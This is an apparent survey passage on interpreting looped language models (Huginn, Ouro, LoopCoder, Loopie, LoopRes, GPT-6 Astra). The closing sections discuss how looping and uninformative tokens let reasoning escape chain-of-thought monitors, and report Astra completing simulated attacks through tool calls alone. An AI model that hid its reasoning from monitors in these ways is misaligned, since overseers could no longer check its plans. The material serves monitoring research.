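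### Huginn through two lenses

Geiping and colleagues made the first readings of Huginn themselves, by plotting how its state moved from loop to loop. For many tokens, the state settled at one point. For the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it orbited. For the word "wrong" in an unsafe request, it drifted steadily in one direction, which they suggest the model could use to count loops. These paths show that the computation differs between tokens, but not what the model is computing.

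In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for content in Huginn's intermediate states. They gave the model arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran it for 16 loops. They decoded the state after each of the four core layers with the logit lens and with the *coda lens*, which first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers. Those layers normally receive only the final state.

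The two lenses gave different readings of the same vectors. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The readings therefore jumped back and forth within every loop instead of moving smoothly towards the answer. Someone who tried only one lens on one layer could have concluded either that Huginn calculates in digits or that its state is meaningless.

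A later result makes the jumps less surprising. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that when a looped model settles, each of its layers usually settles at a different point. The state keeps cycling through these points, and a lens that suits one need not suit the next. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. However, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that the logit lens gave the correct next token its *highest* probability after the fourth core layer. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

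To look for step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues kept the layer that worked best with each lens and selected 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn got right. If the model solved 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the 6 should appear first and the 7 some loops later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Around the sixth loop, their order reversed in most examples. Lu and colleagues left open whether this meant that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer.

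These sums may have been a poor place to look, because Huginn answered only 19 percent of the full set correctly and a model may remember the answers to one-digit sums. Huginn's latent arithmetic is also weak on other problems. On GSM8K, with written steps suppressed, it solved 3.1 percent of problems with four loops and 4.9 percent with 32, and more loops didn't help. With written steps it solved 24.9 or 38.1 percent, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. Lu and colleagues also ran no causal test, and they say that subtler tools might find what theirs missed.

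### What the Jacobian lens measures

Wang and Reid brought one such tool to looped models. Gurnee and colleagues had developed the *Jacobian lens* earlier in 2026 for ordinary transformers. It starts from a simple measurement: if one number in an internal vector changes slightly, how much does each number in a later vector change? For a vector h_v at layer v and a later vector h_t, these sensitivities form a matrix, which the researcher averages over many texts:

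J = average of ∂h_t / ∂h_v

The logit lens scores words with W h, while the Jacobian lens uses W J h, where J translates h into the form it would have by layer t. A tuned lens also translates the vector, but it learns to do so by fitting the model's predictions, whereas J is derived from the model's own computation. A failed translation can reveal something about how the model works.

To use the lens on a looped model, Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer. This gave Ouro-2.6B 192 layers and Huginn, at 16 loops, 68. They averaged over 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. For comparison, they fitted the same lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They ran all of this on one to three graphics processors.

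Wang and Reid's main example was the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To finish it, a model has to identify the country as Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. When they aimed the lens at Ouro's final output, as one would with an ordinary model, it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop. With these lenses, the first loop showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and the second through fourth showed "Italy".

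So Ouro did represent Italy in the second loop, but the lens lost it when translating from there to a later loop. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because the lens carried "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen. In Ouro, it failed across a loop boundary at distances of 32 to 60 layers, although the vectors at both ends contained the concept.

Wang and Reid attribute the break to Ouro's training, which requires the output layer to produce a good prediction after every loop. Each loop therefore ends by turning its results into something close to words, and the next loop turns them back into its own internal form. The plain logit lens works well at the ends of the loops, where its top token is the one Ouro goes on to write 64 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the middle of a loop. In Huginn, the figure stays between 15 and 25 percent throughout the core.

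The lens has a short range in Huginn too, but the pattern is different, because a lens aimed at a given loop works only for the one or two loops before it, whether that loop comes early or late in the run. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at loop 4 shows "Tokyo" at loops 2 and 3, and one aimed at loop 16 shows it at loops 14 and 15. With enough lenses to cover the whole run, Wang and Reid could read the same concept from the second or third loop to the last.

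### Keeping Tokyo and rebuilding Italy

Wang and Reid tested whether a concept that stays readable for 14 loops is stored in memory. Huginn receives a copy of the prompt at each loop, and partway through they switched it to a prompt that differed in one word. The final answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when they switched at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops.

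In a second experiment, they cut off the prompt at loop 8 and left the state alone. Just before the cut, the expected answer had a median rank of 11 in the vocabulary. It fell to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. This result is weaker evidence than the swap, because Huginn never ran without its prompt in training and might break down for that reason alone. Together, the experiments suggest that Huginn repeatedly works out "Tokyo" from the prompt, and that its state keeps the result for only about two loops.

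Ouro also rebuilds its concepts, but from the state that the previous loop passed on, which makes it hard to edit. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another during the computation and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the concept in the second, third and fourth loops worked in 38 percent of trials, close to the 42 percent they got with Qwen. Replacing it in just one of these loops worked in 21 to 29 percent. When an edit to the second loop alone failed, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 and then fell to 44 by the fourth loop, while the original answer returned to first place.

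Deleting a concept is even more misleading. Ouro still answered all 42 problems correctly after a single concept's direction was removed from the second loop. But when Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best accounted for the state, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct, compared with at least 87 percent when they removed ten random directions. The later loops had apparently restored the single concept from related information that remained. Taken alone, the single-concept result would suggest that the concept plays no part in the answer, so Aswal and colleagues' warning about null results applies here too.

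An edit to Huginn has to come late in the loops to have much effect. Removing ten directions in the last stretch of loops made all 28 correct answers wrong, while doing the same in the stretch before it left 27 correct. An experimenter who followed Ouro's rule on Huginn would waste most of the edits, and following Huginn's rule on Ouro would lead them to underestimate how much a concept matters.

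Published readings of LOTUS lack causal tests like these, which support the view that loops can do some reasoning in steps. A longer version of the boot riddle asked for the currency before 2002. In Ouro, words for Italy became more common in the readings with each loop, while "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked in the second loop and then declined. Ouro answered with the Italian lira. In Huginn, words for Italy hardly appeared anywhere, and it answered with the euro. The reading helps explain this mistake, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search couldn't do without the correct solution.

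Zhu and colleagues had argued earlier that Ouro's loops contribute to its decisions. They had it judge whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing, and its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. The answers clearly change between loops, but two sets of unbiased guesses would agree on about half the pairs. The low figure may therefore mean that the answers were biased towards "yes" after one loop and "no" after the other, rather than that Ouro re-evaluated each pair. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this by altering the state.

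The Jacobian lens measures a vector's influence on what comes next, so it misses information that isn't affecting the next token. When Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to remember, the lens recovered at most a few of the words, and the smallest model appeared to remember the most. That ordering reflects the lens more than the models' memory. The lens could also miss a plan that a model was holding for later, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor the model.

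### Eight models and five tests

Comparing only two models can't show which differences come from the type of loop and which come from chance differences in training. So Olszowiec and colleagues, from Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, ran the same five tests on eight models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. Five were carry loops (four versions of Ouro, plus LoopUS, a converted Qwen model), and three were re-read loops (Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo). The tests covered whether the state settles, when the most likely token stops changing, after which loop the model predicts best, whether attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other positions) change roles, and whether the model recovers from noise.

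The states of all three re-read models settled for 98 to 100 percent of tokens, meaning that the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the early ones. Among the carry loops, LoopUS also settled, helped by a component that smooths its state. Ouro-2.6B settled for 93 to 96 percent of tokens and Ouro-1.4B for only 10 to 19 percent, so size makes a difference within one design. Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for 128 loops and also saw it keep drifting. They then tested networks with random weights and found that no version was stable without re-reading, so part of the difference is present before any training.

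In six of the eight models, the token predicted after the first loop was already the final one for 76 to 89 percent of the generated text. Huginn's figure was 33 percent, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90 percent. LoopUS also began at 33 percent but reached 96 percent by its second loop. Huginn may be so gradual partly because it is shallower. One pass through it uses only eight layers, while Rec-OLMo has 14 and Parcae 24. Re-reading the prompt doesn't explain the difference, because Parcae and Rec-OLMo also re-read it and still reach most of their final tokens early.

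Later loops can be worth reading even when they change few tokens. Much of any written solution is routine wording, which a model can predict without reasoning. If the first loop predicts 85 percent of tokens correctly, a solution of 200 tokens still contains 30 that a later loop changes, and one wrong number can make the answer wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version trained further on worked solutions, solved 19.0 percent of a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 76.4 percent with four.

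With more loops than that, the same model did worse, solving 39.3 percent with eight. Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar decline when they measured how well each loop predicted the next word of the prompt. The base versions of Ouro did best at the third or fourth loop and worse at the fifth and sixth, which they had not used since training switched to four loops. The two Thinking models mostly did best at the first or second. In the smaller one, the later loops spoiled 9.1 percent of predictions and corrected 7.0 percent.

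The results for the Thinking models can seem to contradict their olympiad scores because the two tests measure different things. Further training taught these models to write solutions, and there is no reason to expect that it made their later loops better at guessing how a question continues. The state at a prompt token may therefore be poor evidence of what the same loop does when the model writes its answer. Huginn's predictions improved from 45.4 to 62.0 percent over the loops and never got worse.

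Attention heads gave simpler results. In all eight models, heads in the last looping layer kept roughly the same role from loop to loop. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from gathering information to refining the next word. Huginn's stages, however, didn't match those of any ordinary model they knew. A researcher who has worked out what a head does in one loop can probably start from the same description in the next.

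In the noise test, Olszowiec and colleagues added random numbers to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. Noise four times as large as the state reduced every carry model to broken or unrelated text. With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused 25 percent of safety-related requests instead of 73 percent. Only 12 of the 73 changed answers did what the request asked, and many others answered a misread, harmless version of the question, so the model didn't necessarily become harmful. The re-read models produced no more broken text than before, even with noise 50 times as large as the state.

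The noise does not test the two models equally. In Ouro it damages part of the prompt, while in Huginn it changes numbers that were already random, and the prompt arrives intact at the next step. The test therefore mostly confirms where each design keeps the prompt. For the same reason, patching the starting state is a natural causal test for Ouro but would reveal nothing about Huginn.

### What transfers from one model to another

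A lens fitted to one loop of Huginn can be used for all the others, which limits the compute needed however long the model runs. Wang and Reid found that the lenses for different loops were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when they compared layers at the same distance from the target. Further training also made little difference, as most results changed by only a few points when they repeated their experiments on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

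The basic idea of the lens carried over between Ouro and Huginn, but each model needed its own set of targets and its own rule for where to edit. Model size doesn't explain the need for these changes, because the standard recipe worked on Qwen, which has ten times as many parameters as Ouro-2.6B. Progress in reading latent reasoning therefore depends on architecture as well as scale, and a larger model with a familiar design may be easier to read than a small one with a new design.

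Nobody yet knows which feature of the design matters most. Ouro and Huginn differ in whether they re-read the prompt, how training uses the output layer, their starting state and their training data. Wang and Reid studied one pretrained model of each kind and say that only controlled training runs could separate these causes.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that such runs are feasible. They trained models of 730 million parameters on the same data, changing one feature at a time from Ouro's design to Huginn's. Looping only the middle layers raised the score on competition mathematics from 20.8 to 32.8 percent. Adding the re-read prompt helped with coding and with questions that depend on details in the prompt, but lowered the mathematics score by 3.6 points. Starting from random numbers did not consistently help. The complete Huginn design scored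 higher than Ouro's on all ten benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues measured performance, not readability, but running the Jacobian lens on models of this size would take little compute. Their results also give developers a reason to combine features differently, for example by re-reading the prompt without the random start. Findings from Huginn and Ouro would not reliably apply to such a hybrid. Researchers would also have to re-establish how far a lens reaches and which loops an edit has to cover before reading LoopCoder or Loopie, the open looped models of 20 and 40 billion parameters, or the loops that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses.

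## LoopCoder and Loopie: open looped models of 20 and 40 billion parameters

Looped models are no longer limited to a few billion parameters. IQuest Research, an AI laboratory, has built LoopCoder, with 40 billion, and Loopie, with 20 billion. LoopCoder's weights have been public since at least January 2026, yet nobody appears to have published a reading of its internal states. A lack of large models therefore can't be the only reason that readings are scarce. Loopie is a weaker test of that explanation, because its weights may not be public and there is less to read in its loops.

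### LoopCoder runs 80 layers twice

LoopCoder is a model for writing software, released as IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop. Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, describe a stack of 80 layers, with vectors of 5,120 numbers, that runs exactly twice for each token. During the second run, each layer performs two kinds of attention. Global attention draws on the keys and values (the records that attention searches) stored in the first run, and local attention draws on those of the second. A learned gate g mixes the results:

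y = g × y(global) + (1 − g) × y(local)

Information can thus reach the second run through the state passed back to the bottom layer or through the stored keys and values. In a causal test, patching only the state leaves the other route open, and the answer may survive for that reason alone. The technical report mentions position-shifted hidden states in one sentence but describes the design as omitting token shifting in another, so a researcher would have to check the code to see whether the state is shifted.

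Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder*, report that severe instability has held back looped training at large scale. The training signal travels back through every repetition of the same weights, which can make it grow or fade. They therefore folded an ordinary pretrained model into a block that loops and continued training from there, rather than starting from random weights. LoopCoder's pretraining covered more than 12 trillion tokens of code and general text.

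LoopCoder has an Instruct version, which follows requests, and a Thinking version, which still reasons in writing as well as looping. The Thinking version was trained on written reasoning traces and then with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). The table compares both versions' percentage scores on three coding benchmarks with those of unlooped 40-billion-parameter models from the same family.

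| Model | LiveCodeBench v6 | BigCodeBench | FullStackBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped, Instruct | 46.9 | 54.2 | 71.4 |
| LoopCoder, Instruct | 48.5 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| Unlooped, Thinking | 77.7 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
| LoopCoder, Thinking | 81.1 | 50.6 | 59.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the Thinking versions score more than 30 points higher than the Instruct versions, while the second loop adds 1.6 or 3.4 points. On the other two benchmarks, looping lowers the score in three of four comparisons. Most of LoopCoder's advantage on hard problems comes from reasoning that people can already read, not from the second loop.

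### Loopie repeats each layer on the spot

Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and each token uses only a few of them, so it uses about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, gave it 27 layers and ran each one twice before moving to the next, whereas LoopCoder goes through all 80 layers before returning to the first.

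This arrangement, called a layer loop, suits training on many processors because both runs of a layer can happen in the same place. It also gives each layer similar inputs on both runs, instead of inputs from opposite ends of the computation. In a 6-billion-parameter version of Loopie, the layer loop at first did slightly worse than looping the whole stack, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

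However, a layer loop never carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. In Loopie, as in an ordinary transformer, only a written token can do that. Loopie is in effect a 54-layer transformer in which neighbouring layers share their weights in pairs. On Ouro, the lenses worked best at the end of the first pass through the whole network, and Loopie has no such point. A reading of Loopie would cover a large model but reveal little about how a model reuses its own finished results.

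Gao and colleagues trained Loopie from scratch. To keep training stable, they gave the layers small starting weights, so that each pass through them initially changed its input only a little. They also limited the size of the gradients and raised the learning rate gradually at the start. They didn't test how much each measure contributed, so Loopie may have been stable simply because it loops only twice.

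Like LoopCoder, Loopie writes out its reasoning. After pretraining on about 3.5 trillion tokens, it trained on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions and worked solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, with responses limited to 32,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. The model scored 92.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Gao and colleagues don't report how well it does when it has to answer immediately.

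Loopie is described as open source, but its release is doubtful. ArXivIQ's summary *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reported on 23 July that the links to the code and both models led to missing pages. No public copy of the weights seems to have appeared since. For now, LoopCoder is the only one of the two that outsiders can definitely read.

### Why two loops are enough for the developers

The reasons for stopping at two loops differ between the two families. More loops made a successor to LoopCoder worse. They improved the small models that Gao and colleagues tested, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

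In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 billion parameters on the same 18 trillion tokens, varying only the number of loops. Training all four took a million processor-hours in total. The table shows the results in percent. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, and HumanEval+ consists of short programming exercises.

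| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 76.8 |

Yang, Guo and colleagues blame a shortcut that makes the loops faster. Normally, the second run for a token has to wait for the first. In LoopCoder-v2, each position instead receives its left neighbour's earlier state, added to its own embedding:

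bᵢ(r) = eᵢ + hᵢ₋₁(r − 1)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, hᵢ₋₁(r − 1) is the previous token's state after loop r − 1, and bᵢ(r) is the input to loop r for token i. In "10 × 3", the second loop for "3" starts from the embedding of "3" and the state of "×" after the first loop. The model can then compute the second loop for one token and the first loop for the next token at the same time.

The drawback is that a token never gets its own state back. Yang, Guo and colleagues measured this mismatch as the average distance between the states of neighbouring tokens, which stays about the same from loop to loop. They argue that this constant mismatch outweighs the benefit once the benefit starts to shrink.

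Their figures support this only weakly. They measured the benefit of each loop by how much it changed the next-token probabilities. In the four-loop model, the second, third and fourth loops scored 1.75, 1.32 and 1.58, which is not the collapse they describe. They also report that the mismatch is 30 to 45 times as large as the benefit, but the mismatch is a distance between vectors and the benefit is a difference between probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. They don't report results for a three-loop model without the shortcut, which would be a direct test. Performance clearly drops, but the cause is unclear, and the result may not apply to looped models that lack the shortcut.

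Gao and colleagues make an economic argument. The computation per token grows roughly as

C ∝ L × D² × R

where L is the number of stored layers, D is the width of the vectors and R is the number of times each layer runs. Doubling R costs about as much as doubling L, so an extra loop has to compete with extra layers that have weights of their own. In tests on small models, each trained on 250 billion tokens, the benefit of looping was largest at two runs and then fell off quickly. The base model used only about 0.25 billion parameters per token, so they are assuming that the same holds at Loopie's size.

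Two loops also save memory during training. Gao and colleagues started from a 48-layer design with 30 billion parameters, kept 24 layers and ran each twice. This halved the memory needed for the layers' intermediate results, so each processor could handle twice as many examples at once. They used the gain in speed to add three more layers and widen the vectors. Loopie then took as long per training step as the unlooped 30-billion-parameter model and overtook it after about 600 billion tokens. This comparison holds training time equal, but Loopie does roughly 42 percent more arithmetic in its layers.

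If other developers make the same calculation, large looped models will tend to have few loops. Huginn's 32 loops are useful for studying how a computation unfolds, but they meant that pretraining took a very large amount of compute for a model of its size.

### What the developers found inside

Neither the technical report on LoopCoder nor the Loopie paper analyzes internal states. The closest thing to a reading is the analysis of LoopCoder-v2, which has 7 billion parameters, more than the models in most published work. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the models on 500 held-out samples and applied the logit lens after each loop. The correct next token moved up the ranking with every loop. Attention patterns changed most between the first and second loops, and much less after that.

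In the four-loop model, the second loop partly reversed the first loop's change to the state, with a cosine similarity of −0.72 between the two changes. The third loop partly reversed the second's change, with a similarity of −0.46. The states of different tokens varied most after the second loop and were more alike by the fourth.

These measurements show how much each loop does, but not what the states contain. In Carmen's puzzles, they would show whether the second loop made the model more confident about the next word of its solution, but not whether the state held the 30 minutes for the crosswords when the next word was something else. Yang, Guo and colleagues didn't look for intermediate results or change a state to see how the answer changed. They call the third of four loops nearly dead, for example, but didn't test what happens when the model skips it.

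### What it would cost to record LoopCoder

At two bytes per parameter, LoopCoder's weights take up about 80 GB. Saving the state after every layer in both runs takes

5,120 × 160 × 2 = 1,638,400 bytes

or about 1.6 MB for each token. The same recording for GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, takes 768 × 12 × 2 = 18,432 bytes, or about 18 KB. LoopCoder therefore needs about 89 times as much storage.

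A complete recording of LoopCoder on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, at 200 tokens per problem, takes about 430 GB, compared with 5 GB for GPT-2. The LoopCoder recording would fit on an ordinary external drive, and researchers would rarely need all of it. Saving only the state at the end of each run takes 20 KB per token, or just over 5 GB for the whole test set.

Long written solutions are harder to store. A complete recording of 10,000 tokens takes 16 GB, so a thousand such solutions would fill 16 TB. A group could still store that much, but it would be better to choose in advance which positions to record, or to analyse the vectors as the model produces them.

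Processor memory is a bigger constraint than disk space. The weights would fill an 80 GB A100, leaving no room for the computation, so a group would need two of these processors or one with more memory. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, two cost about $1,000 for a week, or 336 processor-hours. Chang and colleagues spent 192 processor-hours training their models of three and eight billion parameters. Generating text may be slow. One user reports 8 tokens a second on an H200, a newer processor with enough memory for the whole model, in a thread on Hugging Face's *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop-Instruct* page. At that speed, a 10,000-token solution takes about 21 minutes and a thousand of them take about two weeks.

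Methods that need gradients, such as the Jacobian lens, use more memory than just running the model. But Wang and Reid used no more than four processors to study Qwen3.6-27B, as did Rizvi-Martel and colleagues to study QwQ-32B. LoopCoder needs more computation per token than either model because it uses its 40 billion parameters twice, so studying it would be expensive for a university group, though not prohibitively so.

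### Software, time and a model to compare with

Standard software can't load the LoopCoder models without custom code, according to *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family*, the page IQuestLab published with the weights. The page refers users who want to serve the models with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to a proposed change to that program. In one Hugging Face thread, a user asks which version of vLLM to use.

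A post on Hugging Face describes a version for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The post's author had to add the second run, the store of keys and values from the first, and the gate. Compressing the weights to about four bits per parameter shrinks the file from 75 to 23 GB, but the model generated only about 0.8 tokens a second in the author's test. The compression also slightly changes the internal vectors, making this version less suitable for precise measurements.

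The custom code is a nuisance for interpretability work but not a serious barrier. Researchers can usually attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output whenever the layer runs. In LoopCoder, the hook would fire in both runs, so they would have to label each copy by run. Tools that expect each layer to run once would need changes. Olszowiec and colleagues have already done this kind of work on eight smaller looped models with different designs.

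LoopCoder is not especially new either. Its repository was public by 7 January 2026, when a user, AlphaOrionis9527, submitted a draft change titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*. LoopCoder has now been available for eleven months. Lu and colleagues published their reading of Huginn five months after its release, and Blayney and colleagues published theirs of Ouro and other looped models about six months after Ouro's release. Recency better explains the lack of published readings for LoopCoder-v2, from June, and Loopie, from July.

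The small number of loops could also put researchers off. LoopCoder has only one handover from the top layer to the bottom, so a researcher can compare the states before and after it but can't follow a gradual change. It still does a lot of hidden computation, with 160 layer runs between one written token and the next, which puts it between Huginn at 32 loops and Ouro-2.6B. Loopie has 54 layer runs, fewer than the 80 in LoopCoder's unlooped sibling, so too little hidden computation is a more plausible reason for researchers to pass over Loopie.

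Controls are harder to obtain. IQuestLab has released the unlooped 40-billion-parameter Instruct model, which has the same number of layers and the same width as LoopCoder. If the logit lens found the same intermediate results in both models, researchers could not attribute them to LoopCoder's second run. A difference would be harder to explain, because the two models were trained differently. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a much better control, the one-loop version of LoopCoder-v2. Multilingual-Multimodal-NLP's *LoopCoder-V2* page on Hugging Face offers weights for the looped model, but it is unclear whether the one-loop version is also available.

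Even with enough money, outsiders could not easily train a matched control. Yao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ARLoop*, point out that many developers of looped models release only the weights, or not even those, and leave the training recipe and data unclear. They count Huginn as the only fully open looped language model before their own. Their release includes a looped model of 1.2 billion parameters and two models of 0.6 billion that differ in how layers draw on earlier results. These models are well suited to controlled experiments, but researchers who use them will again be studying small models.

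LoopCoder also gives researchers less reason to examine its internal states. Its main use is writing software, where there is seldom a known sequence of intermediate results to look for, and anyone who wants to follow its reasoning on a hard problem can use a version that writes it out. IQuestLab's page lists a looped Thinking model but links only to the looped Instruct weights. The Instruct model is the better choice anyway for finding out what the loops do without text. A researcher could give it the riddle about the country shaped like a boot, ask for an immediate answer, and compare the states at the end of the first and second runs. Nobody seems to have published this simple test.

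### Adding loops to an existing model

A group that wants a large looped model with a proper control may soon be able to make one instead of relying on a developer's release. In November 2026, Zhao, Xu and colleagues described LoopRes, a method for adding loops to existing models by fine-tuning, in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*. They have applied it to six models. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

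LoopRes divides the layers of a model in the same way as Huginn and repeats only the middle half. Running that half three times doubles the total computation. A plain loop passes only its latest output to the next loop, but in LoopRes each looped layer can draw on several earlier outputs:

x = Σ αₛ vₛ

Here vₛ is an earlier output, αₛ is the weight the layer gives it, and x is the layer's input. Each weight depends on the output's content and on a learned label for the loop and group of layers that produced it. Zhao and colleagues added the labels because outputs of the same layers in different loops are so alike that the model had difficulty distinguishing them. A layer can use outputs only from the current loop and the one before it.

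That limit prevents later loops from being skipped. In an earlier version without the limit, based on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the path through every loop carried 33.7 percent of the total weight with three loops but just 0.05 percent with seven. Anyone studying the model can use these weights to see directly which loops feed into the result, but not what information the loops pass on.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics and coding benchmarks, in percent. The unlooped models had the same fine-tuning.

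| Base model | Fine-tuned without loops | LoopRes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.6 | 45.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 51.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.1 | 60.6 | 5.5 |

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used 3.1 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Loopie used in pretraining. The larger models trained for the same 12,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues list a public code repository, so other groups could make their own looped models and unlooped twins.

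LoopCoder has no equivalent of the unlooped twin, which starts from the same weights and learns from the same examples as the looped model. A researcher could compare the two to check whether an intermediate result appears only in the looped model. The twin would be an imperfect control because it also does half as much computation per token, so a difference could come from the looped model's extra computation in general rather than from passing results between loops.

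LoopRes models also reason in writing, and their benchmark scores come from responses of up to 32,000 tokens. Their base models had learned to work without loops before fine-tuning, so the loops may mainly improve the choice of each written word. To test whether the loops can perform several steps of reasoning by themselves, researchers would have to make the models answer without writing out their reasoning first. If the gain over the unlooped twin disappeared, there might be little hidden reasoning to read, even at 30 billion parameters.

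## GPT-6 Astra: reported looping in a model outsiders cannot open

On 1 September 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model repeats some of its layers. If that is right, one of the most capable models in existence is a looped model. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, so nobody can record its internal states without the company's permission. By contrast, anyone with enough processors can download LoopCoder or add loops to a Qwen model.

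### What OpenAI has said

Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that The Information relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The reported technique is recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used it for only part of the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny the looping. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to that post. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later, but on 5 December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

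Other outlets state the looping as fact, but they seem to depend on the same report. The best corroboration is that Pachocki defended the amount of computation instead of denying the looping, which would have ended the dispute at once. So Astra probably does loop. How often it loops, through which layers, and whether it receives the prompt again each time, as Huginn does, are unknown.

### Counting depth

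Depth here means the number of layers that a result can pass through, one after another, before the model has to write a token. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains it with a network of four layers. Normally the data pass through each layer once, which gives a depth of four. If layers 2 and 3 run three times, the path becomes

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

and the depth is eight, although the network still stores only four layers. In general, if b layers run r times each and a layers run once, the depth is a + r × b, here 2 + 3 × 2.

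OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for the sake of argument, which would allow Astra a depth of up to 240. Within that limit, Astra could run 120 layers twice, 60 layers four times, or 40 layers once and another 20 ten times. The first design returns its state to an earlier layer once per token, and the last does so nine times. Ouro-2.6B, with 192 layer runs, would also be within a factor of two of GPT-4's assumed depth. Pachocki's figure therefore limits how much work Astra can do between tokens, but researchers can learn almost nothing from it about where to look for that work.

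Astral Codex Ten defends Pachocki by arguing that only a model's depth matters for monitoring, whether that depth comes from looping or from more layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers, twice as many as the largest GPT-2, and nobody objected to the increase. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model with a depth of 100 has to write something down about every 100 layers, and one with a depth of 200 about every 200.

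That argument is sound but incomplete, because depth is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A better-trained model may do more in the same number of layers. The tokens in between may also reveal little, since a model can carry a result forward through a word that is uninformative to a human reader.

### Why Astra still writes its reasoning

According to reports so far, Astra writes a token after its loops, as other looped models do, so it does not use continuous thoughts in the strict sense. In public debate, people often miss this distinction because "neuralese", the popular word for reasoning in vectors, covers both looping and continuous thoughts.

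Pachocki's figure is also evidence against a chain of continuous thoughts, because each thought adds a full pass through the network. With 120 layers, a single thought followed by an answer already has a depth of 240, and the six thoughts of a standard Coconut model would bring it to 840. The figure is too low for such a chain unless Astra has far fewer layers than GPT-4.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why OpenAI would not keep looping until the problem is solved. The first is that each extra loop uses computation that could have produced more written tokens, and at some point writing is the better use. The second is that models learn to reason partly by imitating people who think on paper, while nobody yet knows how to train a model to reason at length in its own vectors. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a transformer's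 reasoning is long enough, it has to pass through written text. Looping lets a model reason for longer before it reaches that point, but does not remove the limit. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra often answers fairly easy problems directly but still needs a chain of thought for harder ones, though a shorter one than earlier models needed.

Astra's written output can leave out its reasons. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra succeeded without writing any reasoning text. It produced only tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. Commands are also tokens, so they can carry results back to the bottom layer without including the reasons for the commands.

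### The critics' case

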